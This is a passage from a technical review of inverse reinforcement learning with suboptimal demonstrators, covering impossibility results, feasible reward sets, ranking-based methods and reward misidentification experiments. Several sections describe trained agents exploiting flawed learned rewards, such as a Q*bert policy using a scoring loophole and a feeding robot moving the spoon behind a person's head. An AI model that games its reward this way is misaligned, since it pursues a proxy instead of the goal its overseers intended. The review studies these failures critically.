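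This ignorance can lead the observer to adopt a policy with high regret, which is the gap between the policy's return and the best achievable return. Using an earlier result on corrupted rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the observer adopts, its regret under some reward is at least half of the largest regret possible. Watching the agent for longer does not help, since the observer already knows the agent's policy.

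An obvious reply is that a planner that ignores its reward is absurd, and that a preference for simple explanations should remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. For the slow runner, who wants speed but is bad at running, their argument produces three rival explanations:

| Planner | Reward | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
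| Outputs the observed policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | The runner wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the runner does, 0 for anything else | The runner does exactly what it wants |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the runner does, 0 for anything else | The runner always does what it wants least |

Each of these absurd pairs can be written as a program for the observed policy plus a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter, because applying its planner to its reward must reproduce the policy, so these pairs are among the simplest available. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer, because it has to specify the size of every human bias.

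Reversing the sign of the reward causes a problem that does not depend on the conjecture. Suppose the runner wants to stand still, but its planner flips the sign of any goal and then plans as badly as a novice. The two reversals cancel, so the runner behaves like a novice who wants to run. This explanation is at most a few symbols longer than the sensible one. The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is very short.

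The proof shows that simplicity cannot replace knowledge about the demonstrator's errors, but it does not show that much of this knowledge is needed. A single correct comparison between a better run and a worse one excludes both the zero reward and the reversed reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call such added information normative assumptions, because it concerns what counts as good or rational behaviour and cannot come from observation alone.

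### How accurate a reward must be to beat the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues accompanied D-REX, their method of ranking runs by added noise, with a condition that guarantees better performance than the demonstrations' average. They write the learned reward as a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. Let e be its largest error in any state. The learner beats the demonstrator if

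J(best) − J(demonstrator) > Δ + 2e / (1 − γ)

J is the true expected return with discount factor γ. Δ is the largest difference, across features, between the learner's discounted total and that of the policy that maximizes J. The right-hand side limits how far the learner's return can fall below that policy's. If this limit is smaller than the demonstrator's shortfall, the learner must outperform the demonstrator.

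With γ = 0.99, a reward of one at every step adds up to a discounted total of 100. Suppose the best policy averages 0.9 per step and the demonstrator 0.5, a gap of 40 in total. A reward error of up to 0.1 uses up 20 of this gap and leaves 20 for Δ, while an error of 0.2 uses up all of it. A better demonstrator is harder to beat, so it leaves less room for error. If the demonstrator averages 0.8, the gap is only 10, and the error must be below 0.05 even when Δ is zero.

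The term Δ drops out if reinforcement learning finds a policy that maximises the learned reward, because the best policy under the true reward cannot then earn more of the learned reward than the learner. The remaining term, e, covers every state that either policy might visit, including undemonstrated states. The condition therefore assumes successful extrapolation without showing how to achieve it. It is also sufficient but not necessary, and checking it requires the true reward.

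### How much a comparison rules out

Brown and colleagues argue that rankings make the learned reward more accurate. In their example, an expert chooses among three actions, one of which is far worse than the other two. A reward of 1 for the expert's choice and 0 for both alternatives fully explains the expert's behaviour. But if the best action later becomes unavailable, an agent with this reward has no reason to avoid the terrible one. A ranking of all three actions supplies the missing information that the terrible one is worse than the other alternative.

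They measure the remaining ambiguity as the volume of weight vectors that fit the available information. If run 2 is better than run 1, the weights w must satisfy

w · (Φ₂ − Φ₁) > 0

where Φ is a run's vector of discounted feature totals. Each comparison therefore keeps one half-space of weights, as in the Bayesian method for failed grasps. Brown and colleagues prove that a ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowledge of the optimal policy does. That follows because the full ranking includes the fact that the optimal policy beats every other. A ranking of poor demonstrations does not include it, so the theorem does not show that such a ranking is better than one expert.

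A second result concerns comparisons whose half-spaces are random. If each comparison removes half of the wrong weight vectors that are left, then removing x% takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

comparisons. Seven are enough to remove 99%, and ten to remove 99.9%.

The halving assumes, among other simplifications, that a random comparison is equally likely to eliminate any wrong weight vector, but vectors close to the true one are harder to eliminate. A wrong vector at an angle of θ degrees to the true one remains after a random comparison with probability 1 − θ/180. With only two features, all angles are equally common, and the average share left after k comparisons is 1/(k + 1). Seven comparisons then leave 12.5%, and removing 99% takes 99 comparisons.

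With 100 features, almost every wrong vector is nearly at a right angle to the true one, so the halving rule is close to correct. However, the remaining volume is a poor guide to how close the surviving vectors are to the true one. After seven random comparisons, less than 1% of the volume remains, but the typical surviving vector is still about 87 degrees from the true one. A reward with those weights would be almost useless for judging which runs are better.

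Real rankings are less informative than random ones because the runs in them tend to differ in the same few ways. For the runner whose speed and crouch both decrease as noise increases, every comparison imposes the same constraint on the two weights, so half of the weight space remains consistent with the rankings even after thousands of comparisons. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random constraints on the true reward is infeasible. Noisy runs are a good substitute for random constraints only to the extent that noise changes the features separately.

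### Declaring how bad a demonstrator is

A coach may be unable to rank a novice's attempts, or to say what is wrong with them, and still be confident that the novice gets within 20% of the best possible score. Kim and colleagues use bounds of this kind. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a number ε_k, and the method keeps every reward r that satisfies

max r·d − r·d_k ≤ ε_k

The vector d_k is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, scaled to sum to 1, and the maximum is over the occupancy measures d of all policies. The left-hand side is the demonstrator's shortfall, which is how much more reward the best policy for r would earn. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. Without a fixed scale, any reward could satisfy any bound if multiplied by a small enough number.

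The rewards that pass form the feasible reward set. Researchers had previously defined such sets mostly for optimal demonstrators (ε = 0). With several demonstrators, Kim and colleagues keep the rewards that satisfy every bound. The constraints are linear in the reward, so a linear program can search the set. The method needs no model of how people err, such as the exponential formula in maximum entropy IRL.

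Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of rewards. It does so exactly when some reward in the set would make the new demonstrator worse than declared. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test, which guarantees shrinkage if the new bound is below the share of the demonstrator's visits that go to new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already visited. If earlier demonstrators covered 100 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time elsewhere, any bound below 0.002 guarantees shrinkage. The bounds in their grid experiment were 0.1, far above this threshold, so the simpler test does little to explain why the method worked there.

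### A case with one state and three actions

Suppose there is one state and three actions, with true rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Demonstrator A splits evenly between actions 1 and 2 and earns 0.45 on average. Demonstrator B splits evenly between actions 1 and 3 and earns 0.35. The best policy earns 0.6, so the demonstrators fall short by exactly 0.15 and 0.25, which we take as the declared bounds.

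A's bound excludes the reward (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), under which A would earn 0.2 and fall short by 0.4. B's bound allows that reward but excludes (0.35, 0.65, 0), under which B would fall short by 0.475. In general, A's bound keeps the rewards of actions 1 and 2 within 0.3 of each other and the reward of action 3 at or below 0.433. B's bound keeps the rewards of actions 1 and 3 within 0.5 of each other and the reward of action 2 at or below 0.5.

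The wrong reward (0.3, 0.45, 0.25) satisfies both bounds, with shortfalls of only 0.075 for A and 0.175 for B. An agent that maximises it would always take action 2 and earn a true reward of 0.3, less than either demonstrator earned. Knowing that A outperforms B, even by exactly 0.1, does not exclude this reward, because it gives the same margin. With exact bounds, only a demonstrator who takes action 1 more than two-thirds of the time could rule it out.

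The possible rewards form a triangle, so it is easy to calculate how much of it each piece of information leaves:

| Information | Share of rewards left | Share of those under which action 1 is best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 33% |
| Bound on A | 26% | 44% |
| Bounds on A and B | 20% | 50% |
| An optimal expert | 33% | 100% |
| An optimal expert and both bounds | 10% | 100% |

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) covers the setting in the last row, which combines one optimal expert with several suboptimal ones of known quality. The optimal expert determines which actions are best, and the suboptimal experts limit how much worse the other actions can be. Here, they limit the advantage of action 1 to 0.3 over action 2 and 0.5 over action 3.

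Poiani and colleagues find that a suboptimal expert helps most if it behaves very differently from the optimal one but performs nearly as well. An expert that behaves identically to the optimal one adds nothing, and neither does one whose shortfall in performance is only very loosely bounded. Their method can therefore narrow down a reward whose best policy is already known, but it does not address the slow runner, for whom no optimal demonstration exists.

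### What an upper bound leaves open

An upper bound on a demonstrator's shortfall from the optimal reward limits how bad the demonstrator can be, but does not establish that the demonstrator is bad. The slow runner averages 1 m/s when speeds up to 5 m/s are possible. If the reward is speed, the shortfall is 4. If the reward is the negative of speed, the shortfall is only 1, since standing still would be best. A correct upper bound of 4 allows both rewards, whereas a lower bound of 2 would exclude the wrong one, the negative of speed.

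*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) allows such lower bounds by defining the feasible set for a demonstrator whose shortfall lies in a known range. Even an exact shortfall may not determine the reward. In the three-action case, the exact shortfalls for A and B leave two possible rewards, the true one and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), under which action 2 is best.

Upper bounds never exclude a reward that is the same everywhere, because every demonstrator is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues therefore choose, from the rewards the bounds allow, one that maximises the gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse. If there is no natural baseline, they suggest a policy that acts uniformly at random.

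In the three-action case, this rule with a random baseline selects exactly (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). It succeeds because A and B take action 1 half of the time, more often than chance. With a single demonstrator who always takes action 2, and a correct bound of 0.3, the same rule selects (0, 1, 0). Choosing within the set this way again assumes that demonstrators favour good actions, so it can fail when they share a bad habit. Kim and colleagues describe other ways to narrow the set, including known performance gaps between demonstrators and a penalty on state-action pairs that nobody visited.

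### The two recovery theorems

Kim and colleagues measure success by the optimal policy's largest shortfall across the rewards left in the set, which is 0.3 in the three-action case. They prove two limits on this shortfall, and both assume that the declared bounds do not exclude the true reward.

The first theorem limits the worst shortfall to

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

where d* is the optimal occupancy measure, d is that of any demonstrator or mixture of demonstrators, and ε is the matching bound or average of bounds. The first term adds up the absolute differences over all state-action pairs. For a demonstrator who makes 5% of its visits to the wrong pairs, this term is 0.1, and with a bound of 0.02 the limit is 0.12. For A it is 1.15, which is no help because a shortfall can never exceed 1 on this scale. The theorem is useful only if some demonstrator, or some mixture, comes close to optimal behaviour.

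The second theorem can apply even when no demonstrator is nearly optimal. For a tolerance δ, a reward is seriously wrong if the optimal policy scores more than δ below the best policy for that reward. The theorem requires that, under every seriously wrong reward, the optimal policy outperforms some demonstrator by more than ε − δ, where ε is the bound on that demonstrator's suboptimality. The best policy for the wrong reward then outperforms the demonstrator by more than (ε − δ) + δ = ε, which violates the bound and rules out the reward. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough for any positive tolerance.

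The condition is easiest to imagine in a task with many separate parts. In the grid of portals, a reward may be wrong about one portal and right about another. A demonstrator who doesn't know the second portal can then expose the error if the declared bound is nearly tight. The one-state case has only one decision, so if a reward is wrong about it, there is no other part of the task where the optimal policy could outperform the demonstrator.

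These theorems do not guarantee that an agent trained on the recovered reward will behave well, because a constant reward also gives the optimal policy a shortfall of zero, which is a perfect score. The scores in the grid experiment have the same limitation, and the selection rule there has to exclude such rewards. With demonstrators who each knew one portal, the score of Kim and colleagues' method improved from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty, while maximum entropy IRL stayed at about 0.55. With demonstrators of increasing skill, the score of Kim and colleagues' method improved from 0.428 to 0.002.

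### Where likelihood and ranking stay wrong

Kim and colleagues also construct datasets on which their bounds work and the older estimators fail. Their dataset for maximum entropy IRL has one state and two actions. A good demonstrator takes action 1 almost always, while many bad demonstrators always take action 2. The estimator is given the identities of the bad demonstrators and uses a lower rationality parameter for them, fixed in advance.

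Suppose the rationality parameter is 5 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the bad ones, and the good demonstrator takes action 1 in 99% of cases. Thirteen bad demonstrators are enough to make the most likely reward favour action 2 by at least 0.5, because their small individual effects on the estimate add up. In the feasible set, their loose bounds exclude nothing, and the good demonstrator's bound of 0.01 limits action 2's lead to about 0.01. Estimating the rationality parameters from the data would not help, because thirteen demonstrators who always take the same action would look highly rational.

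The example against ranking is less convincing. It has three actions, and only action 1 has true reward. One demonstrator always takes action 1, two almost always take action 2, and one always takes action 3. The estimator receives three comparisons, which rank each of the other demonstrators above the one who takes action 3. With rewards restricted to the same scale as before, the ranking loss puts all the reward on action 2, because two of the three comparisons favour it.

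However, those data omit the two comparisons in which the best demonstrator beats the demonstrators who take action 2. A full ranking would include them, and adding them makes the same loss put all of the reward on action 1. The feasible-set method also receives more information here, because one of its declared bounds identifies the best demonstrator as optimal. The example therefore shows that incomplete comparisons can mislead a ranking loss, but not that ranked demonstrations do.

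### When a declared bound is wrong

A bound that is too loose keeps the true reward in the set but also keeps more rewards that are wrong. At the extreme, a bound of 1 excludes no rewards.

A bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward, and then neither recovery theorem applies. In the three-action case, suppose someone swaps the two bounds, giving 0.25 for A and 0.15 for B. Under the true reward, B falls short by 0.25, which exceeds its bound, so the true reward is excluded. Kim and colleagues' selection rule now picks (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), which still favours action 1 but reverses the order of the other two. An agent with this reward would choose the worse of those two if action 1 became unavailable.

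Wrong bounds produce no warning, because the constant reward always satisfies them and the set of feasible rewards is therefore never empty. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown bounds by starting with loose values and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. But measuring that performance requires some independent judgement of what is good, which the bounds were supposed to supply.

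### Finite and continuous spaces

Kim and colleagues prove their theorems only for finite sets of states and actions, as do Poiani and colleagues. No result described here shows that demonstrators who are all suboptimal can determine the reward of a runner or robot arm with continuous states and actions. Kim and colleagues also offer a neural-network version without these guarantees. It limits the best achievable return only through state-action pairs in the data, so it does not check what an agent could earn at a speed nobody demonstrated. They tested it on a language model that calls arithmetic tools, not on a robot, and the learned model preferred the optimal response to a slightly flawed one in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for maximum entropy IRL.

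The obstacle is partly statistical. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati et al., 2024) explains that the data needed to learn a feasible set grow with the number of states. It proves that the set cannot be learned efficiently in large or continuous state spaces without further assumptions, even if the reward and the dynamics are linear in known features. The proof also covers suboptimal demonstrators.

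One proposal is to score each reward's compatibility with the demonstrations instead of computing the whole set of compatible rewards. The score depends on how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal under that reward. A user can submit a reward and learn whether this shortfall is within the declared range. In the linear setting, the amount of exploration needed depends on the number of features instead of the number of states, so a candidate reward can be tested even in a large state space. However, many wrong candidates may pass the test.

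*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) handles continuous states and actions. It describes all the costs under which an observed policy is optimal, then approximates the problem with a finite set of functions and randomly sampled constraints. It bounds the error of the resulting cost, assuming that the dynamics and the cost change smoothly. But it also assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, so its results don't cover suboptimal demonstrations.

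### Learning the link between behaviour and reward

A different solution is to learn from examples how people's behaviour relates to their goals. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, collect behaviour on many tasks whose rewards are known. They train a network to predict the reward of any state from a few recorded trajectories:

1. One part of the network reads the trajectories and summarises the task as a vector.
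2. Another part combines this vector with a state and predicts the state's reward.
3. Training minimises the squared error on states with known rewards.
4. For a new task, the network reads new trajectories, and reinforcement learning maximises the predicted reward.

The method avoids the impossibility result because the training pairs contain information about how the demonstrators err, so nobody has to describe their errors. Suppose that in the training data, 80% of the people who ran at 1 m/s had been told to run fast and 20% to run slowly. If the reward is the speed for the first group and minus the speed for the second, the best prediction of the weight on speed for a new person who runs at 1 m/s is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The sign is wrong for the minority who were told to run slowly, but the method cannot distinguish them from the others by their running alone.

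Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the predicted reward approaches this kind of average, and a policy maximising it earns the highest expected return possible given the observed behaviour. The proof allows continuous states and actions if the spaces are bounded and closed. It also assumes that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds the global minimum, and that the labelled states cover the whole space. Most importantly, it assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour.

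The method was tested in Meta-World, a simulator of robot-arm tasks, with 1,280 training tasks and 100 demonstrations of each. Performance is 1 if the arm reaches the goal, or brings the object to it, and 0 if it ends no closer than it started. In one test, the demonstrator reached towards the goal but never picked anything up. The learner still scored 0.82 at picking up and placing an object, compared with 0.90 for training on the true reward. Behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL all scored zero or less.

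In the hardest test, the arm circled around a wrong position in every demonstration, so methods that rely on ranking or on comparing demonstrators would fail. The table shows how the results depended on the number of training tasks and the number of labelled states per task.

| Training tasks | Reaching, 100 states | Reaching, 10,000 states | Pick and place, 100 states | Pick and place, 10,000 states |
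|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 1,280 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

Training on the true reward scored 0.96 for reaching and 0.90 for pick and place. The method can correct a systematic error if different goals still lead to different behaviour, as they do when the arm misses in a predictable way. It failed mainly where there were gaps in the labelled states, because the network predicted rewards that were too high there and reinforcement learning exploited the error.

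These demonstrators followed scripts, and the simulator supplied every reward label. To use human demonstrators, researchers would have to assign them known goals and record many attempts, and the demonstrators would have to err in the same way on the new task as on the training tasks. Small departures from this consistency may matter in continuous control. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that when actions are continuous, even a tiny error in the assumed model of behaviour can cause a nearly unlimited error in the inferred reward.

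## Whether the learned cost matches the demonstrator's intent

Most of the experiments so far end with a comparison between the learner's true return and the demonstrator's. Researchers often treat a higher score for the learner as a sign that the method inferred what the demonstrator was trying to do. That conclusion combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
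|---|---|
| The policy outperforms the demonstrator | The true returns of the demonstrations and of the trained policy, over all training runs |
| The learned reward tracks the true return | Both returns for many runs, including runs that the trained policy produces |
| The learned reward is what the demonstrator wanted | Knowledge of the goal from outside the demonstrations, and tests in situations where rival goals call for different behaviour |

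None of these claims implies the others. A reward can be accurate on recorded runs and still produce a useless policy, and a policy can outperform the demonstrator by maximising something the demonstrator never cared about.

### Accurate rewards and useless policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested the ranking loss under nearly ideal conditions. They trained an expert policy on the true reward, replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 runs. They labelled all 52,326 pairs of runs by true return, so every label was correct. The data included expert runs without random actions, so the learned reward did not have to extrapolate beyond the best demonstration.

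The experiments used three tasks. In Reacher, a two-link arm must touch a target. In the other two, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth or scratches an itch on a person's arm. For each task, a reward network was fitted to the pairs, and a policy was trained on the learned reward for a million steps. Test accuracy in the table is the share of 1,770 new pairs that the learned reward ranked correctly.

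| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The poor behaviour came from the learned reward rather than from a failure of reinforcement learning to optimise it. Tien and colleagues checked this by scoring both policies with the learned reward. On Reacher, it gave a return of 45.0 to the policy that rarely touched the target and 3.4 to the policy that usually touched it. It also scored the worse policy higher on the other two tasks. They use the term reward misidentification for cases where a learned reward has a low test error but leads to poor behaviour when an agent optimises it.

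With larger datasets, the success rate on feeding rose from 6% with 780 pairs to 60% with 52,326, but the rate on scratching stayed at about zero. On Reacher, the success rate rose from 4% to 10% and test accuracy improved, but the average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

### What the rewards had learned instead

In the feeding task, the true reward includes a penalty for the distance between spoon and mouth. The network received the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Along one axis, this position, d, is negative in front of the face and positive behind the head. The correct reward term is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. Nearly all recorded runs approached from the front, where −|d| equals d, and the network learned something close to d. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the mouth and sometimes past it, behind the person's head.

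A small calculation, using only the spoon's final position in each run, shows how little this error lowers test accuracy. Assume that 95% of runs end in front of the face and 5% behind it, with both groups spread evenly over the same range of distances. A reward equal to d then orders every pair of front runs correctly, every pair of rear runs wrongly, and about half of the mixed pairs correctly, so its overall accuracy is 95%. Yet the position that maximises this reward is the farthest point behind the head, which is as bad as any position in the data.

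On Reacher, the trained arm folded up and spun. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the torques, but the reward network also received the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the joints' angular velocities. In the recorded runs, high velocity coincided slightly more often with high reward, so the network learned a small positive weight for velocity. If that weight is 0.02 per unit of velocity, a joint moving at 5 units adds only 0.1 to the learned reward at each step, but a joint spinning at 50 adds 1.0.

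Tien and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the irrelevant inputs, which they call distractor features. Performance on Reacher improved drastically when they removed all of them, and it fell almost linearly as they put more back. Removing distractors did not help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's relative position, which the reward depends on.

Missing inputs caused a different failure. When the reward network for the feeding task received no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network received all the relevant inputs. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted observations succeeded 99% of the time, so the failure came from the reward network, which could not learn preferences that depended on the food.

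Scratching was the hardest task to learn from comparisons. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, moves far enough from its last point of contact and does not press too hard. The network received all the quantities needed to work this out, but it learned a roughly constant weight for each input. Larger networks and more data did not help. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred, but someone who can supply that input has already defined much of the task.

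### Why optimisation finds the errors

Test accuracy is an average over runs like those in the training data. Reinforcement learning maximises the learned return, so it favours behaviour whose reward the network overestimates. These overestimates often occur outside the data, where no comparison has corrected them. In the feeding example, the few runs that end behind the head hardly affect test accuracy, but a policy that fully optimises the learned reward ends up behind the head every time.

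Mislabelled comparisons made the problem worse without lowering test accuracy. Tien and colleagues simulated a labeller who usually chooses the better run but sometimes errs when two runs are close, which made about 3% of the labels wrong. The resulting rewards did at least as well on the test pairs as those learned from perfect labels, but the policies trained on them were far worse. Some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. By contrast, T-REX's performance on Hopper held up with about 15% of pairs mislabelled.

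A more direct check is to compare the learned reward with the true one. Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this without training a policy. It first removes differences that cannot change which policy is best, such as a different scale or an added constant. It then computes

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Someone has to choose the set of states and actions over which to compute ρ, and Tien and colleagues found that this choice can reverse the result:

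| Learned reward | Distance on the reward's training data | Distance on data from policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Feeding, perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, some wrong labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The larger network's correlation with the true reward is slightly higher than the smaller network's on its training data (about 0.91 against 0.89), but zero on the data that policy training produced. The feeding rewards also reverse their order, but all four of their distances correspond to correlations between 0.95 and 0.97. Differences this small would not be enough to tell that one reward leads to a much worse policy.

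When the network could not observe the food, the EPIC distance was 0.684 even on the training data, a clear sign of error. The error was visible without any optimisation because it affected ordinary runs.

These results affect how to interpret the correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 that Chen and colleagues reported for SSRR, which fits a reward to a curve relating noise to performance. They computed the correlations partly on runs that neither SSRR nor D-REX had trained on, which is better than using the training runs alone. But the relevant runs are those of the policy that eventually maximises the reward, and these do not exist when the reward is fitted. Chen and colleagues also found that SSRR ranked two runs correctly 85% to 88% of the time on the three locomotion tasks, against 68% to 80% for D-REX. The SSRR policies did well even though its ranking accuracy was lower than that of the rewards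 that failed in Tien and colleagues' experiments. Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor guide to performance across different tasks.

### Remedies and their tests

Tien and colleagues tried to keep the policy close to the reward's training data by penalising it for straying, but the policies got worse. They trained a classifier to distinguish the reward's training data from the data produced during policy training, and used it to estimate how far the policy had strayed. They then subtracted this estimate from the learned reward, with weights from 0.01 to 10. The classifier was fixed before policy training began, so the agent could find behaviour that both the classifier and the reward network scored wrongly. Tien and colleagues still think that another form of penalty might work. The offline method of Sestini and colleagues, which keeps actions close to recorded ones, did well on locomotion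 data but was not tested on these tasks.

Another remedy is to collect comparisons on the new behaviour. Tien and colleagues repeatedly drew ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old runs, and continued training the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, test error was very low but the policies were still poor. This experiment, which they describe as preliminary, shows that adding comparisons during training does not guarantee a fix, though a different schedule or more new runs per round might have done better.

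Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tried to choose the comparisons more carefully. Their method, IMPEC, keeps a sorted list of runs and asks a person to add runs to it one at a time. It picks the run whose place in the list should reveal most about the reward network's weights. Sorting also yields more comparisons per answer. With 31 runs already in order, five questions are enough to place another, and its position implies how it compares with each of the 31.

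Chen, Toyer and Shkurti tested IMPEC on six small grid worlds with built-in misleading cues. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. The recorded agents walk to the goal and stop there, so still water predicts success and a reward network can learn to value it. An agent that maximises this reward can stand still anywhere. IMPEC raised the average return from 12.9 to 18.1 on the simplest task and from 8.7 to 17.7 on one with lava, mainly because fewer of its five training runs learned the wrong goal. On two of the six tasks the gain was negligible. The researchers call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong" and note that the method may be sensitive to wrong answers, and they did not test it on continuous control.

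Choosing which recorded runs to ask about can help only if some runs fit one explanation of the demonstrator's intent but not another. If every run that reaches the goal has still water and every other run has ripples, asking about them in any order won't show whether the demonstrator cares about reaching the goal or keeping the water still.

A person can clarify which feature they care about by giving a reason for their preference. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue, so choosing the large box could equally reflect a preference for red. The person therefore adds a short explanation, such as "because it picks up the large box".

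Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a trainable network to turn each trajectory τ into a vector φ(τ). A fixed language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. The reward is the inner product of φ(τ) and θ. ReCouPLe splits φ(τ) into a part that points along ψ and a part at right angles to it, which splits the reward in two:

r(τ) = φ∥(τ)·θ + φ⊥(τ)·θ

The ranking loss applies only to the first term, so the stated reason has to account for the preference. In the stricter of two versions, another loss penalises any difference in the second term between the two trajectories. A third loss prevents the first term from making up the whole reward.

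In one test, Hwang and colleagues trained the reward on objects whose colour and size were correlated, then swapped the colours. The other test used robot-arm tasks that shared some of the same reasons. They report reward accuracy up to 1.5 times that of the baselines when conditions changed, and policy performance up to twice that of the baselines on new tasks.

The reasons people give for their choices do not remove the ambiguity entirely. If colour and size always go together, the losses alone don't prevent the network from representing redness along the direction meant for "large box", because this would fit every comparison just as well. Sharing reasons across tasks helps, since it is harder for the network to confuse the two when the same reason also explains choices between boxes of other colours. People may also misstate their reasons, or give only one of several.

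### Higher scores without the demonstrator's goal

Conversely, a policy can outperform the demonstrator even when the learned reward is wrong. The clearest examples come from Atari games, where the score makes the comparison easy.

On Pong, the best demonstration given to T-REX lost by 6 points, and the policy trained on the learned reward lost by an average of 2. But Brown and colleagues found that the reward favoured long games without a large win or loss. This is probably because weaker players lose faster, so among poor demonstrations a longer game is a better one. An agent trained on this reward will improve until it can keep the game going, but the reward doesn't encourage it to win after that.

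On Q*bert, T-REX scored 32,346, about 40 times the best demonstration, but its learned reward did not predict the true scores of better runs well. The agent had learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

D-REX scored 22,544 on Q*bert, against 850 for the best demonstration, by exploiting a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. Brown and colleagues exclude Q*bert when they average D-REX's gains over the Atari games. Their comparison agents, rewarded only for survival, scored 17,074 on Q*bert, about three-quarters of D-REX's score, and beat the best demonstration on three of the seven games without any information about the demonstrator. D-REX's Atari agents also had an incentive to survive, because a function compressed the learned reward into the range from 0 to 1 before they received it. Every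 step therefore gave a positive reward, whatever the network had learned.

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, beat demonstrators largely by rewarding novelty. Their method, ILDE, adds three rewards:

1. An imitation reward from a discriminator, as in GAIL.
2. A novelty reward for transitions that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly.
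3. An exploration bonus for states that are far from others the agent has recently visited.

In tests on six Atari games, ILDE received only the first tenth of a recording that ended when the player first died. Its average score was a multiple of the demonstrator's. The full method was also compared with versions that lacked one part.

| Rewards used | Games where it beat the demonstrator | Average score |
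|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 of 6 | 5.33 |
| No imitation reward | 5 of 6 | 4.71 |
| No novelty reward | 2 of 6 | 0.64 |
| Imitation reward only | 1 of 6 | 0.37 |

Without the imitation reward, the demonstrations only define what counts as familiar, and the agent gets more reward for doing something else. It still beat the demonstrator on five Atari games because Atari games tend to award points for reaching new situations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and state that their gains do not come only from extrapolating the demonstrator's intention. On four MuJoCo tasks, where novelty fits the goal less well, the improvements were smaller. On Walker2d, the full method scored 998 and an earlier method based on novelty alone scored 997.

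Researchers who claim to have inferred intent should therefore compare the learned cost with rewards that don't depend on the demonstrator's aim, such as survival or novelty. GAIL's success on Hopper suggests that locomotion tasks need such comparisons too.

### How experimenters choose what to report

Nearly all of these experiments use simulated demonstrators trained on the benchmark's reward, which the experimenters also use to rank or score the runs. They assume that the demonstrator wanted to maximize that reward, so a learned reward that matches it counts as a correct inference about intent, even though the simulated demonstrators have no intent.

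Errors in a learned reward are also hard to detect on standard benchmarks. In a locomotion task, for example, many imperfect rewards still make the body run forward. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti built their grid worlds because they thought Atari and MuJoCo were poorly suited to testing whether a learner confuses a goal with its correlates. A better test correlates two features in the training data and then separates them, as Hwang and colleagues did with colour and size.

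In the Atari tests of T-REX and in all the D-REX tests, Brown and colleagues also trained three policies on each reward and reported only the one with the highest true return. If the results of separate training runs follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. They treated the baselines the same way, so the comparison between methods is fairer than the comparison with the demonstrator, but methods whose results vary more still gain more from this selection. A person training a household robot has no true return to use for picking the best policy.

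In SSRR, the selection came one step earlier. Chen and colleagues learned five rewards and trained policies only on the one that correlated best with the true reward. This probably raised the correlation very little, because the standard deviation of the five correlations was 0.025 or less on every task. The effect on the policies is harder to judge, because Cui and colleagues later found that policies trained on rewards with correlations above 0.9 could do anything from running well to earning negative returns. Reporting results for every learned reward and every training run would show how often the whole procedure works.

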